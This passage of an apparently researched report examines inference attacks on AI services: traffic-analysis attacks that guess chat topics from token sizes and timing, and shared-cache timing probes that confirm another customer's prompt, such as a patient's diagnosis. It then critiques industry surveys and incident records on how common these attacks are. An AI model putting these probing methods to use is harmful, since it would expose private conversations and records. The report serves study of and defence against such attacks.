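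They scored each attack by its average precision across all detection rates, where 100% means the attack ranked every money-laundering conversation above all the others. Their results table shows 12 of the 28 models above 98%, although the text gives the number as 17. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models.

Real surveillance would be harder because the topic would be rare. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering, an attacker could catch 20% of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms, but their data can't support so strong a claim. Even if a classifier had wrongly flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated questions, that would show with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 1 in 3,900. Among 10,000 ordinary conversations, it might still raise 2.6 false alarms on average, against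 0.2 correct ones, so as few as 7% of its flags would be right. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading these projections conservatively. They also tested only one narrow question, and a broad topic such as "health" would probably be harder to recognise.

They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to act or never replied. All the results above predate these fixes.

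OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each message, as the internet company Cloudflare had done after Weiss and colleagues' work. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The other defences McDonald and Bar Or tested had similar effects on a model that was unusually hard to protect. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the attack's score from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding fake messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

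McDonald and Bar Or think the padding probably removes the practical risk from current methods. This is plausible despite a score of 92.9%, because even a high score can come with many false alarms when the topic is rare. In their main experiment, one model scored 93.4%, but the projected precision was only 2.3% for an attacker trying to catch 10% of the target conversations. Padding doesn't hide timing, though, and timing alone gave scores of up to about 85%.

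In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested a broader task, sorting conversations into six categories such as coding, summarising and mathematics. They were right 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. They also identified which of ten models was replying, with 97.7% accuracy. But they ran the models on their own server, used only 60 different prompts, and assumed that every conversation belonged to one of the six categories. Their results show that the signal exists in newer tests too, but don't show that commercial providers' fixes have failed.

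An observer who only listens leaves no trace in the provider's logs, so any current use of this method would probably not appear in incident counts.

### Finding another customer's prompt in a shared cache

Providers save computing by caching the work a model has done on a prompt and reusing it when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. A reply that uses the cache starts sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that this can leak information because, in a typical shared system, the label on each cached piece depends only on the text, not on who sent it, so one customer's prompt can speed up the reply to another's.

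Suppose a clinic's software always begins its prompts with a long standard form, followed by the patient's name and diagnosis. An attacker who knows the form and the name can send both with one possible diagnosis after another. An unusually fast reply suggests that the text is already in the cache because the clinic recently sent it. The attacker has to get all the preceding text exactly right, and gets only one good measurement per guess, because sending a guess adds it to the cache. Many systems also store text in blocks, so a one-word difference may not affect the reply time until the block is full.

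For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for these partly repeated prompts with 250 for entirely new ones, and reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

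Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chat model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within one customer's organisation. On services that shared a cache between customers, the average precision for recognising a cached prompt from the attacker's own timings ranged from 71% to 90%.

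These results show that an attacker can check a guess about a prompt, but they don't show that anyone can read an unknown one. The researchers also knew exactly what they had planted, and very long prompts make the time saved easier to see. The timings did reveal that OpenAI's search model was a decoder-only transformer, which the company had not disclosed, because the pattern of cache hits was possible only with that design.

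Gu and colleagues told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. That simple fix closes the leak between customers, though people in the same organisation with different access rights could still probe each other's prompts. But the provider then repeats work whenever two customers use the same standard text. Developers have since proposed ways to keep some of the savings, and *Where the Savings Go* (2026) lists several from this year, including CachePrune and CacheSolidarity. A provider could instead delay fast replies so that they take as long as slow ones. This would still save computing, but customers would lose the speed.

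## What industry surveys report about prevalence

Several companies that sell security products or advice have asked security managers how often attackers target their AI systems. The answers range from 13% to 99% of organisations in a year. Managers can report only the attacks that somebody noticed, and many inference attacks look like ordinary use.

Most of the published results don't mention inference attacks. The exception is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), whose figure for model inversion works out at about 3% of a group of organisations that had all suffered a data breach.

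### The figure for model inversion

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study, and IBM sponsored, analysed and published it. Ponemon held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these organisations, 13% had a security incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach, and another 8% weren't sure. Organisations in the 13% could name more than one type of incident. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages, taking 13% of 600 as 78 organisations.

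| Type of incident | Share of organisations with an AI incident | Approximate number | Share of all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 30% | 23 | 4% |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 | 3% |
| Model evasion | 21% | 16 | 3% |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 | 2% |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 | 2% |

Quoting the 24% without its base makes inversion sound nearly eight times as common as it was in the sample. The 48 organisations that were unsure whether they had an AI incident add some uncertainty. If all of them did, and the same share involved inversion, the number of organisations with inversion incidents would rise from 19 to about 30, or 5% of the sample.

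Inversion ranks above evasion because of about three organisations. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval in a small sample shows how little that means:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval for inversion (19 of 78) runs from about 16% to 35%, and the interval for evasion (16 of 78) runs from about 13% to 31%. The two overlap across most of their range.

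Chance could easily explain why 19 organisations reported inversion and 16 reported evasion. If no organisation reported both, 35 reported one or the other, and 35 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least as uneven as 19 to 16 about 74% of the time. Even if all 16 organisations that reported evasion also reported inversion, only three would have reported one type without the other. All three would have reported inversion, and three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in four.

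All of this assumes the 78 were a random sample, but they weren't. Ponemon used judgement to choose whom to approach, and IBM warns readers not to apply confidence intervals to the data, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives. Nobody tested whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. IBM also believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes. These organisations might have fewer AI incidents than average, but they might also notice more of the ones they have.

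It isn't clear what the 19 organisations meant by "model inversion" either. The 2025 report describes evasion as making a model misbehave by manipulating its input, but doesn't define inversion. Researchers use the word in several senses. A manager whose chatbot had printed a customer's file from a connected database might well have chosen that term.

It is also unclear how the organisations identified model inversion, because the attacker's queries look ordinary and the results are put together elsewhere. Across all the breaches in the study, the organisations' own teams and tools found 50%, outsiders such as researchers and police found 31%, and the attackers disclosed 19%. An employer who has worked out an employee's diagnosis has no reason to disclose it, unlike a thief who wants a ransom, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. The 3% may therefore be too low because most inversion goes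 unnoticed, or too high because some of the 19 cases were misidentified.

The study also leaves out some attacks by design. Every breach in it compromised between 2,960 and 113,620 records. The employer's attack on the hospital concerns one record, so it wouldn't have put the hospital in the sample on its own. The breakdown by type covers only AI systems that the organisation had approved. Another 20% of organisations reported an incident involving "shadow AI", tools that employees use without approval, and IBM gives no figure for inversion among those incidents. Finally, healthcare made up 2% of the sample, or about 12 hospitals and clinics, which is far too few for an estimate about hospitals.

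### Inversion's cost and its missing share

The next study covered 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) announced that more than 20% of them had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. A summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), gives the figure as 21%. That is about 126 organisations, compared with 78 the year before.

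Part of this increase may come from a new answer option. The two most common causes in 2026 were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads, at 27% each. About 34 of the 126 organisations reported cloud misconfiguration, which wasn't among the five types in the 2025 results. If those 34 reported nothing else and would have answered "no" a year earlier, the comparable figure for 2026 would be 92 organisations, or 15%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the comparable rise from 13% could be anywhere from about two percentage points to the full reported increase.

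IBM's announcement and web pages don't give inversion's share for 2026, but they include enough to estimate a rough upper limit. If inversion was an option in the same question, it was no more common than the top answers. At 27%, it would have affected 34 organisations, just under 6% of the sample.

One of the four headline numbers on the web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is the $6 million average cost of a breach involving inversion. A companion article, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), gives the figure as $6.07 million. This made inversion the most expensive type of AI incident, ahead of prompt injection at $5.89 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million.

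These averages probably rest on a few dozen organisations at most. If 30 organisations reported inversion, the difference between its average cost and that of prompt injection would total $5.4 million across them, which a single expensive breach could explain. The inversion average also includes the full cost of each breach, and inversion may have been only part of what went wrong.

The cost of a breach also depends on where the victim is. Baker Donelson reports that breaches in the United States cost an average of $11.5 million. American organisations made up 11% of the 2025 sample, and if their share was the same in 2026, breaches elsewhere averaged about $4.2 million. If 26% of a group were American (eight organisations out of 30, instead of three), its average would be about $6.1 million even if inversion added nothing to the cost. The published summaries don't give the locations of the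 organisations that reported inversion, so it is too early to conclude that inversion is unusually expensive.

IBM's 2026 article defines model inversion as inferring or reconstructing sensitive training data by analysing a model's outputs. This covers reconstructing a typical record, extracting memorised text and, arguably, membership inference. It excludes copying the model and probing a filter to prepare an evasion. If respondents used the same definition a year earlier, the 3% refers to inference about training data in general, but nothing shows that they did.

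Even IBM's usage is a little loose. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM researchers grouping inversion with prompt injection as "behavioral attacks" that "undermine how AI models reason and respond". The description fits prompt injection well, but inverting the hospital's classifier does not change the scores it gives.

### Categories that might include inference

Cisco (2025), which sells networking and security products, surveyed many more people for its *Cybersecurity Readiness Index*. The 8,000 respondents were business leaders with cybersecurity responsibilities at private companies in 30 markets, and they answered online in January and February 2025. Of these, 86% said their organisations had experienced AI-related security incidents in the past 12 months. Cisco lists five types:

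| Type of AI-related incident | Share |
|---|---|
| Model theft or unauthorised access | 43% |
| Social engineering that attackers enhanced with AI | 42% |
| Attempted data poisoning | 38% |
| Prompt injection | 35% |
| Training data exposure | 26% |

"Training data exposure" is the category closest to inference. It would cover an attacker who extracts patient records from a model, but also a hospital that accidentally leaves its training file on a public server. The hospital's mistake involves no inference and is much easier to discover. A membership test might not count, since it exposes no new record.

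The survey category "model theft or unauthorised access" is even harder to use, because it would also cover a former employee who logs in with an old password and takes nothing. Cisco's sample includes companies with as few as 10 employees. Many of those presumably have no model of their own worth stealing, so unauthorised access probably accounts for most of the 43%.

The base for these percentages is also unclear. If it is all 8,000 respondents, 2,080 companies had training data exposed. If it is only the 86% who reported an incident, the number is about 1,790, or 22% of the sample. For anyone interested in inference attacks, the breadth of the category is a bigger problem.

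The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific between March and May 2025. Over the previous 12 months, 29% of their organisations had experienced attacks on the infrastructure of generative AI applications, 32% had experienced attacks on an AI application through its prompt, and 62% had experienced deepfake attacks, in which an attacker imitates a real person's voice or image.

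Getting a chatbot to recite its training data is an attack through the prompt, so the 32% could include a few such cases. But Gartner describes prompt attacks as getting a model to produce biased or malicious output, which would lead most respondents to think of manipulation rather than leaks.

### Breach counts without an inference category

None of HiddenLayer's three annual survey announcements gives a figure for inference attacks, although the company sells protection against them.

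HiddenLayer (2024) surveyed 150 leaders in IT security and data science. It reported that 77% of companies had identified breaches to their AI in the past year, while only 14% of the leaders said their companies were planning and testing for adversarial attacks on their models. HiddenLayer's announcement of the results doesn't break the breaches down by type.

The second survey, of 250 IT leaders, does break down breaches, but by source rather than by what the attacker learned. Malware in models from public repositories accounted for 45%, chatbots for 33% and third-party applications for 21%. *Top 5 AI Threat Vectors in 2025* (Pearcy, 2025), an article based on the same survey, mentions "unauthorized data extraction" as one way attackers exploit chatbots, alongside prompt injection and other manipulation. The 33% may therefore include some inference attacks, in an unknown proportion. The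 article also lists model theft among the top five motives for attacks on AI, again without a percentage.

For the third survey, HiddenLayer (2026) questioned 250 IT and security leaders. Public repositories were again the most cited source of breaches, at 35%, and AI agents were linked to one breach in eight. The announcement doesn't give the share of organisations that had a breach, but 31% didn't know whether they'd had one, so at most 69% can have said yes.

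The highest figure comes from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which surveyed 2,800 executives and security practitioners. It reported in December 2025 that 99% of organisations had experienced at least one attack on an AI system in the past year. Cybersecurity Dive's account of the survey contains no breakdown by type of attack.

| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Figure | Closest answer to inference |
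|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 2024 | 150 security and data science leaders | Identified a breach of their AI | 77% | None announced |
| HiddenLayer, 2025 | 250 IT leaders | Definitely had an AI breach | 74% | None announced |
| HiddenLayer, 2026 | 250 IT and security leaders | Don't know if they had an AI breach | 31% | None announced |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 breached organisations | AI incident that led to a breach | 13% | Model inversion, 24% of the 13% |
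| IBM, 2026 | 602 breached organisations | Breach that targeted AI | 21% | Model inversion, share not announced |
| Cisco, 2025 | 8,000 business leaders | Any AI-related incident | 86% | Training data exposure, 26% |
| Gartner, 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders | Attack through an AI application's prompt | 32% | None announced |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2025 | 2,800 executives and practitioners | At least one attack on an AI system | 99% | None reported |

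### Why the figures run from 13% to 99%

Suppose the hospital finds out that the software company copied its classifier with 50,000 queries, and has no other security incident that year. Its security manager could truthfully tell Palo Alto Networks that the hospital had experienced an attack on an AI system. The manager could also report an AI-related incident to Cisco and choose "model theft". Managers could reasonably disagree about whether to report it to HiddenLayer as a "breach". IBM would probably not have included the hospital, because the attacker didn't compromise thousands of records.

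This difference in wording seems to matter more than the choice of respondents. IBM studied only organisations that had already suffered a data breach, which should raise its figure. Its total for organisations that had an AI incident is still the lowest in the table, because IBM counted only incidents that led to a breach.

Prompt attacks allow a closer comparison, since three companies asked about something similar at nearly the same time. In IBM's sample, 2% of organisations (about 13) reported prompt injection. Gartner found 32%, roughly fifteen times IBM's rate. Cisco's figure was 35%, or 30% of the sample if it applies only to companies with an incident. The gap between IBM and Cisco is about as wide for data poisoning, where Cisco's category explicitly includes attempts. A survey that counted attempts at model inversion might also find many more than 3%. Nobody can work out how many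 more, because a failed inversion attempt looks like ordinary customer use.

The results also depend on how sure respondents have to be. In the 2025 HiddenLayer survey of 250 IT leaders, 74% said they had definitely had an AI breach, but according to Pearcy, 98% believed they had likely had one. That is about 185 organisations by the first measure and about 245 by the second. The 98% figure is close to Palo Alto Networks' 99%.

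Broad answer options raise totals further. Cisco counts AI-enhanced social engineering, such as a phone call in a cloned voice asking an accounts clerk to transfer money. The target is the clerk, and the company may not use AI at all. Without this option, the share of companies reporting an AI-related incident could fall from 86% to as low as 44%, depending on how many reported nothing else. Only 49% of the same respondents had experienced a cyberattack in the past year, so at least 37% reported an AI-related incident but no cyberattack. Some of them may have been thinking of accidents, such as an employee pasting confidential data into a chatbot.

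The surveys also cover different kinds of companies. Those in HiddenLayer's first survey had an average of 1,689 AI models in production, and the respondents to its second were responsible for securing or developing AI. A company with that many models has far more to attack than one of the ten-person firms in the Cisco survey. The surveys probably also differ in how much care went into each answer. Ponemon held nearly six interviews per organisation, with people who knew about the breach, whereas an online survey usually relies on one person's memory.

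### What respondents are able to notice

Many respondents had little way of knowing whether anyone had attacked their AI. Only 45% of respondents to Cisco's survey thought their company had the resources and expertise for a comprehensive AI security assessment. At least 41% therefore reported an AI-related incident without being confident that their company could properly assess its AI. 60% said their IT teams couldn't see the specific prompts that employees send to generative AI tools. Such a company would have trouble telling whether an employee had extracted something from a model.

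In the second HiddenLayer survey, only 32% of companies used a technology solution to monitor or defend their AI, according to Pearcy. At least 42% of respondents must therefore have been certain of a breach without such a tool. They could have known because malware in a downloaded model was the most common source of breaches, and ordinary security software can catch malware, though not a membership test.

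Poor detection affects the mix of reported attacks as well as the total. Malware leaves a file and a compromised plug-in leaves a login record, but inference through an interface may leave only a list of normal requests. An organisation that improves its monitoring could therefore report more inference attacks the next year even if attackers' behaviour did not change.

Surveys also miss some incidents because organisations take time to detect them. IBM found that organisations took an average of 181 days to identify a breach, so a survey about the past 12 months may miss many attacks from the later part of that period. IBM avoids much of this problem by studying known breaches, but it still misses inference attacks that nobody ever discovers.

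### Sponsors' interests

Most of these sponsors sell products that managers might buy if the findings worry them. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and security automation products that its findings favour, but adds that this doesn't make the data wrong. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes IBM's study as one that security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget", so its readers may also have an interest in high numbers. Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security, concluded that securing cloud infrastructure could prevent many attacks on AI.

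These interests can't explain the whole range, because IBM also has products to sell, yet its 2025 report described security incidents involving organisations' AI as limited "for now". Gartner recommended strengthening existing controls and adding targeted measures rather than making sweeping changes. A sponsor's interests probably have more effect on which results it puts in the headline. IBM, for example, featured the cost of inversion without its frequency.

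HiddenLayer's announcements have the clearest problems. The company headlined its 2025 release with a rise in AI breaches, based on 74% of organisations reporting that they had definitely had one, up from 67% the year before. But its headline figure that year was 77%, which would make 74% a fall. The 77% may have included respondents who were less certain, though HiddenLayer doesn't explain the change. Even the rise from 67% to 74% could be chance. With random samples of 150 and 250, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 16.

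The 2026 release contains a similar slip. It reports that 76% of organisations considered shadow AI a definite or probable problem, "up from 61% in 2025", and calls this one of the largest shifts in the data. But the 61% appears in the 2024 release, and the 2025 release gave 72% for a slightly different wording. HiddenLayer also describes 31% as "over a third", and the web summary of the same report refers to more than 500 security professionals, while the release gives 250. These discrepancies don't bear directly on inference attacks, but anyone using these surveys to follow a trend should check each year's original figures.

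### What surveys add

In anonymous surveys, managers disclose incidents that they keep from everyone else. In the 2025 HiddenLayer survey, 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI-related breach because they feared for their reputation. A year later, 53% of respondents said they had withheld a report, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. IBM's study didn't collect information that would identify an organisation, which probably made it easier for respondents to be frank. Even carefully compiled public records are likely to miss a large share of these incidents.

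A larger sample also helps, once the question is clear. If both surveys had used random samples, the margin of error would be about one percentage point for Cisco's 26% figure on training data exposure, compared with nine or ten for IBM's 24%. With 8,000 respondents, Cisco could estimate even a rare attack separately by company size or industry, provided the survey had an answer option covering only that attack.

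Supply-chain compromise was the most common type of AI incident in IBM's 2025 study, and compromised APIs, applications and plug-ins tied for first place in 2026. Malicious models from public repositories ranked first in the HiddenLayer surveys of both years. None of these results would be very convincing alone, but because different sponsors found similar things, together they are decent evidence that the AI breaches organisations discover come mostly through ordinary weaknesses in software and suppliers. A security team with a limited budget could reasonably start there. The surveys are weaker evidence about what attackers do overall, because a compromised plug-in is much easier to discover than an inference attack.

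Ponemon's interviewers spoke to people at the roughly 19 organisations that reported inversion. The inversion figure would be much more informative if they had also asked what information the attacker obtained, whether it came from the model's training data or from a connected file, and how anyone found out.

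## What academic studies and incident records report

In the most detailed academic survey of practitioners, 24 people said that someone or something had got around one of their AI systems, but none described an inference attack. Public incident records also contain few clear cases, although such attacks could easily go unrecorded.

### The attacks organisations fear

In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues report on interviews that they and other Microsoft staff held at 28 organisations. At each one, the interviewers spoke to a developer and a security specialist (sometimes the same person), went through a list of attacks, and asked which would affect the organisation most.

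| Attack | Answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors (hidden patterns that trigger an output the attacker chose) | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 2 |

The answers add up to 29, although each respondent could pick only one attack, and the paper doesn't explain the extra answer. Perhaps the developer and the security specialist at one organisation disagreed. Poisoning would still come first if it had one fewer answer.

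These figures show which attacks the organisations were concerned about, not which ones they had experienced. Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so most were choosing from a list of attacks they knew little about. Publicity may also have influenced their choices. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages, and one financial company mentioned Tay.

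The ranking also depends on how the attacks are grouped. Model inversion and membership inference together received 7 answers, fewer than poisoning. Adding model stealing, which NIST also lists under privacy, brings the total to 13, more than poisoning alone but fewer than the 14 for poisoning and backdoors combined.

The sample leaned heavily towards organisations with reasons to worry about security. Ten of the 28 were in cybersecurity, five were in healthcare, and none were startups. Even so, one security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

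### What practitioners have seen

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. The researchers asked the 24 (17.3%) who said yes to describe the most severe case in their own words.

| Type of account | Number | What respondents described |
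|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | Users spamming a job-search system; image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles (two accounts) |
| Poisoning | 2 | Data labellers stalling or sabotaging the work; systems retrained to give false outputs |
| Data breach | 6 | "Incorrect data access" and similar |
| Other security incident | 4 | Hijacked computing power (two accounts), intercepted traffic, a botnet |
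| Unclear | 9 | No text, "no details", "brute force attacks" and similar |

Only five accounts, or 3.6% of the sample, described attacks on machine learning. That count may be too high, because the two respondents who mentioned vehicles doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The most detailed account was about employees of a partner company who felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the labels they were supposed to produce.

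None of the five involved membership inference or model stealing, but the six data breaches could conceivably include some inference attacks. The researchers assumed these breaches had nothing to do with machine learning but said they could not be sure. If all six breaches and all nine unclear accounts were inference attacks, about 11% of respondents would have seen one. That is very unlikely, but the published answers don't rule it out.

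The questions also gave respondents little opportunity to mention an inference attack. Seventeen of the 24 had seen more than one circumvention, and eight had seen more than four. Together they had seen at least 70 but described at most 24. A membership test that did no visible damage would rarely be a respondent's most severe case. The word "circumvention" also fits such a test poorly, because the model gives the attacker the same kind of answer it gives everyone else.

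Also, fewer than half of the respondents said they had models in production, so many may have had no deployed model to attack. However, the researchers recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Members of that community would probably be better than most at recognising an inference attack.

### An invented threat and a misplaced answer

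The same survey asked respondents how relevant several attacks were to their work. The researchers included an invented threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training, to check whether people would call anything relevant if it sounded technical enough.

Some respondents reported high concern about this attack, which doesn't exist, but on average they rated it far below the real ones. On the researchers' numerical scale, it scored 0.26, compared with 1.71 for both membership inference and model stealing, 1.99 for evasion and 2.37 for poisoning. The ratings therefore contain some information, but the concern about a nonexistent attack makes them poor evidence of how exposed a company is.

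All respondents saw the attacks in the same order, with poisoning first. The researchers think poisoning's higher score may partly reflect respondents getting tired as they went on, though they note that it also ranked first in Kumar and colleagues' interviews. The differences between membership inference, model stealing and evasion were small enough to be due to chance.

Respondents who considered membership inference relevant mostly cited the risk of a data breach. One worried that clients could learn about their competitors. Those who dismissed it often said that their data wasn't sensitive or that the attack didn't fit their use of AI. Healthcare workers were not significantly more concerned than others, but there were only 18 of them, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

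One respondent to the membership question had seen users try different comments to find out which ones triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then share what they learned so that others could get past them. This is probing to prepare an evasion, and it reveals nothing about whose data trained the filters. Counting answers by question would wrongly record it as a real case of membership inference. It would count as inference under Sestito's broad definition, which includes repeated querying for any purpose.

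The respondent gave this account only after reading descriptions of particular attacks. A survey that described each attack and asked whether respondents had seen it would probably collect more cases than one general question about circumventions, but also more misunderstandings like this one.

### How many systems give attackers enough access

Low counts could simply mean that few models are open to outsiders. To find out, Grosse and colleagues ran another survey from April to July 2023, asking 271 practitioners who could access their models and data.

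A membership test normally requires the attacker to submit inputs and see the outputs. In this survey, 37.3% of respondents, or about 101 people, said that third parties could do both. A quarter (25.1%) gave third parties no access to the training data, queries, outputs or parameters, and another quarter left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered.

The researchers assumed that property inference requires access to the model's parameters, which only 4.8% of respondents made available. Overall exposure to property inference is probably higher, because some methods work from a model's scores or generated text. The survey also asked how many queries a third party could send.

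| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Many published attacks on models need more queries than most companies allow. Of 40 papers on model stealing, 25 used between 100 and 100,000 queries. These limits affect membership inference less, because many methods need only one answer from the target for each record.

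Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of vulnerable systems may help explain why researchers have found so few AI security incidents. This explanation fits property inference better than membership inference. If 37% of systems give enough access for a membership test, restricted access might cut the number of attacks by about two-thirds, but not to almost zero.

The 37.3% also excludes clients and employees, whom the survey treated separately from third parties. The hospital's partner clinics are clients, so if only they had access, the hospital could truthfully say that no third party could query its classifier, even though a clinic's manager could run a membership test.

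Access doesn't mean an attack would succeed. The researchers chose not to measure overfitting or memorisation, which largely determine how much a model leaks. Some respondents with open models had also published the training data, so there was nothing left to infer.

### Counting cases in public records

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes attack techniques and includes case studies. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, counts 42 case studies. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that ATLAS draws on both real cases and demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system to test its security, so the 42 are not all malicious attacks. Researchers carried out both the Cylance and Proofpoint attacks in the catalogue.

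Cunningham (2026), who manages research at a MITRE centre, describes a new ATLAS filter that makes this difference easier to see by sorting techniques by maturity. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS rates membership inference as "feasible", not "realized", so by that rating ATLAS contains no known cases of malicious membership inference.

ATLAS has no separate count for some other kinds of inference. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, lists attribute inference, property inference and prompt stealing among the attacks that ATLAS does not show. ATLAS's entry for membership inference also covers facts about the whole dataset, so any case of property inference would add to that entry's total.

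The AI Incident Database is much larger. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, based on 5,499 reports. But it covers failures and harms of every kind, including many that involve no attacker, such as a biased hiring model.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, selected about 320 incidents involving 47 AI companies from those recorded up to December 2024. They classified 11% of these, or about 35, as compromises of privacy. This is the closest category to inference about people, but like Cisco's "training data exposure", it describes the harm and not the method. They also found that model theft and adversarial examples accounted for less than 10% of reported incidents.

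These attacks get far more attention in research than in incident records. Piao and colleagues found that model extraction and inversion made up a quarter of the AI security papers at four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. That share doesn't show how common the attacks are, because a paper only has to demonstrate that an attack can work. Zhang points out that an attack can count as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions. In a collection of 1,162 papers on attacks and defences, Zhang found that security conferences had published about twice as many on attacks as on defences.

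Studies that combine several records have the same problem with mixed totals. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) assembled 93 threats, 26 of them from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from academic papers. They call the ATLAS cases "real-world incidents", which is misleading if readers take it to mean attacks by criminals. They also found that ATLAS lacked some threats, including the theft of commercial language models through their interfaces and leaks of memorised data.

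In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) focused more narrowly on security. They combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and found only 32 incidents. Many of these happened because organisations had not followed ordinary good practice in security and privacy. The researchers also complain that published reports leave out crucial information about the company and its AI, so no one can thoroughly investigate what the attackers wanted. Without that information, it can be hard to tell a demonstration from a malicious attack.

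*Top AI Security Incidents* (2025), from the security company Adversa AI, is an even smaller collection, with a stated total of 16 cases. It attributes 35.3% of its incidents to prompt injection, which matches 6 out of 17 but no whole number out of 16, so the percentages probably come from 17 cases. The summary mentions data leakage as another type of failure but has no category for inference.

| Record | Total | What else the total includes |
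|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, March 2026 | 1,366 incidents | Discrimination, misinformation and failures without an attacker |
| Piao and colleagues | About 320 incidents | The same, for 47 companies only |
| ATLAS, as counted by Vectra AI | 42 case studies | Demonstrations by researchers and red teams |
| Foundjem and colleagues | 93 threats | 55 threats taken from academic papers |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2024 | 32 incidents | Incidents that ordinary security practice could have prevented |
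| Adversa AI | 16 or 17 incidents | AI agents that made bad decisions |

Dividing one of these totals by another does not give a rate of inference attacks. The 35 privacy incidents, for instance, include some that were not inference attacks and leave out some inference attacks on those 47 companies. The best-documented cases of malicious querying are still the distillation campaigns against Claude and other commercial models, in which the attackers wanted to copy a model's abilities, not learn about its training data.

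### Why a membership test leaves so little trace

Suppose the employer submits one employee's record to the hospital's classifier through a friend at a partner clinic. The hospital's log shows one more patient from a clinic that submits dozens a day. The score is correct, the server runs normally, and no file leaves the hospital. The employer concludes that the employee has a serious illness and quietly passes them over for promotion.

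The hospital has suffered no harm that it could notice, and the employee who was harmed doesn't know why and wouldn't think to blame a classifier. Any complaint would go to an employment tribunal or a union, and would probably be recorded as discrimination. Successful evasion, by contrast, often produces something visible, such as spam in an inbox or a bill for a patient who wasn't at high risk.

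In the 2023 survey, 7.7% of respondents had made the model itself public. Anyone who downloads such a model can test records against it in private, so there is no log to check.

Most incident databases also rely on media articles rather than reports from the organisations involved, according to *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a proposal for classifying AI security incidents. The paper predicts that this will change when laws such as the EU's AI Act make reporting mandatory. That should bring in incidents that companies have kept quiet about, but companies can't report attacks they haven't detected.

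An outsider who discovers a leak may have nowhere to report it. Piao and colleagues found no channel for reporting security flaws at 96 of the 264 AI companies they examined, and only 48 had policies that mentioned AI flaws. Researchers who find a leak can publish a paper about it, whereas malicious attackers have good reason to keep quiet. The public record will therefore tend to contain more research demonstrations than malicious attacks, even if malicious attacks are more common.

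How common membership tests could be, given the 2022 survey, depends on how often organisations notice them. Suppose the 139 practitioners surveyed were a random sample and would have described any membership test they had noticed. If organisations noticed every test, finding none among 139 would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2% had experienced one. If they noticed one in ten, the limit would rise to about 21%. If they noticed one in fifty, the survey would be consistent with every organisation having experienced one.

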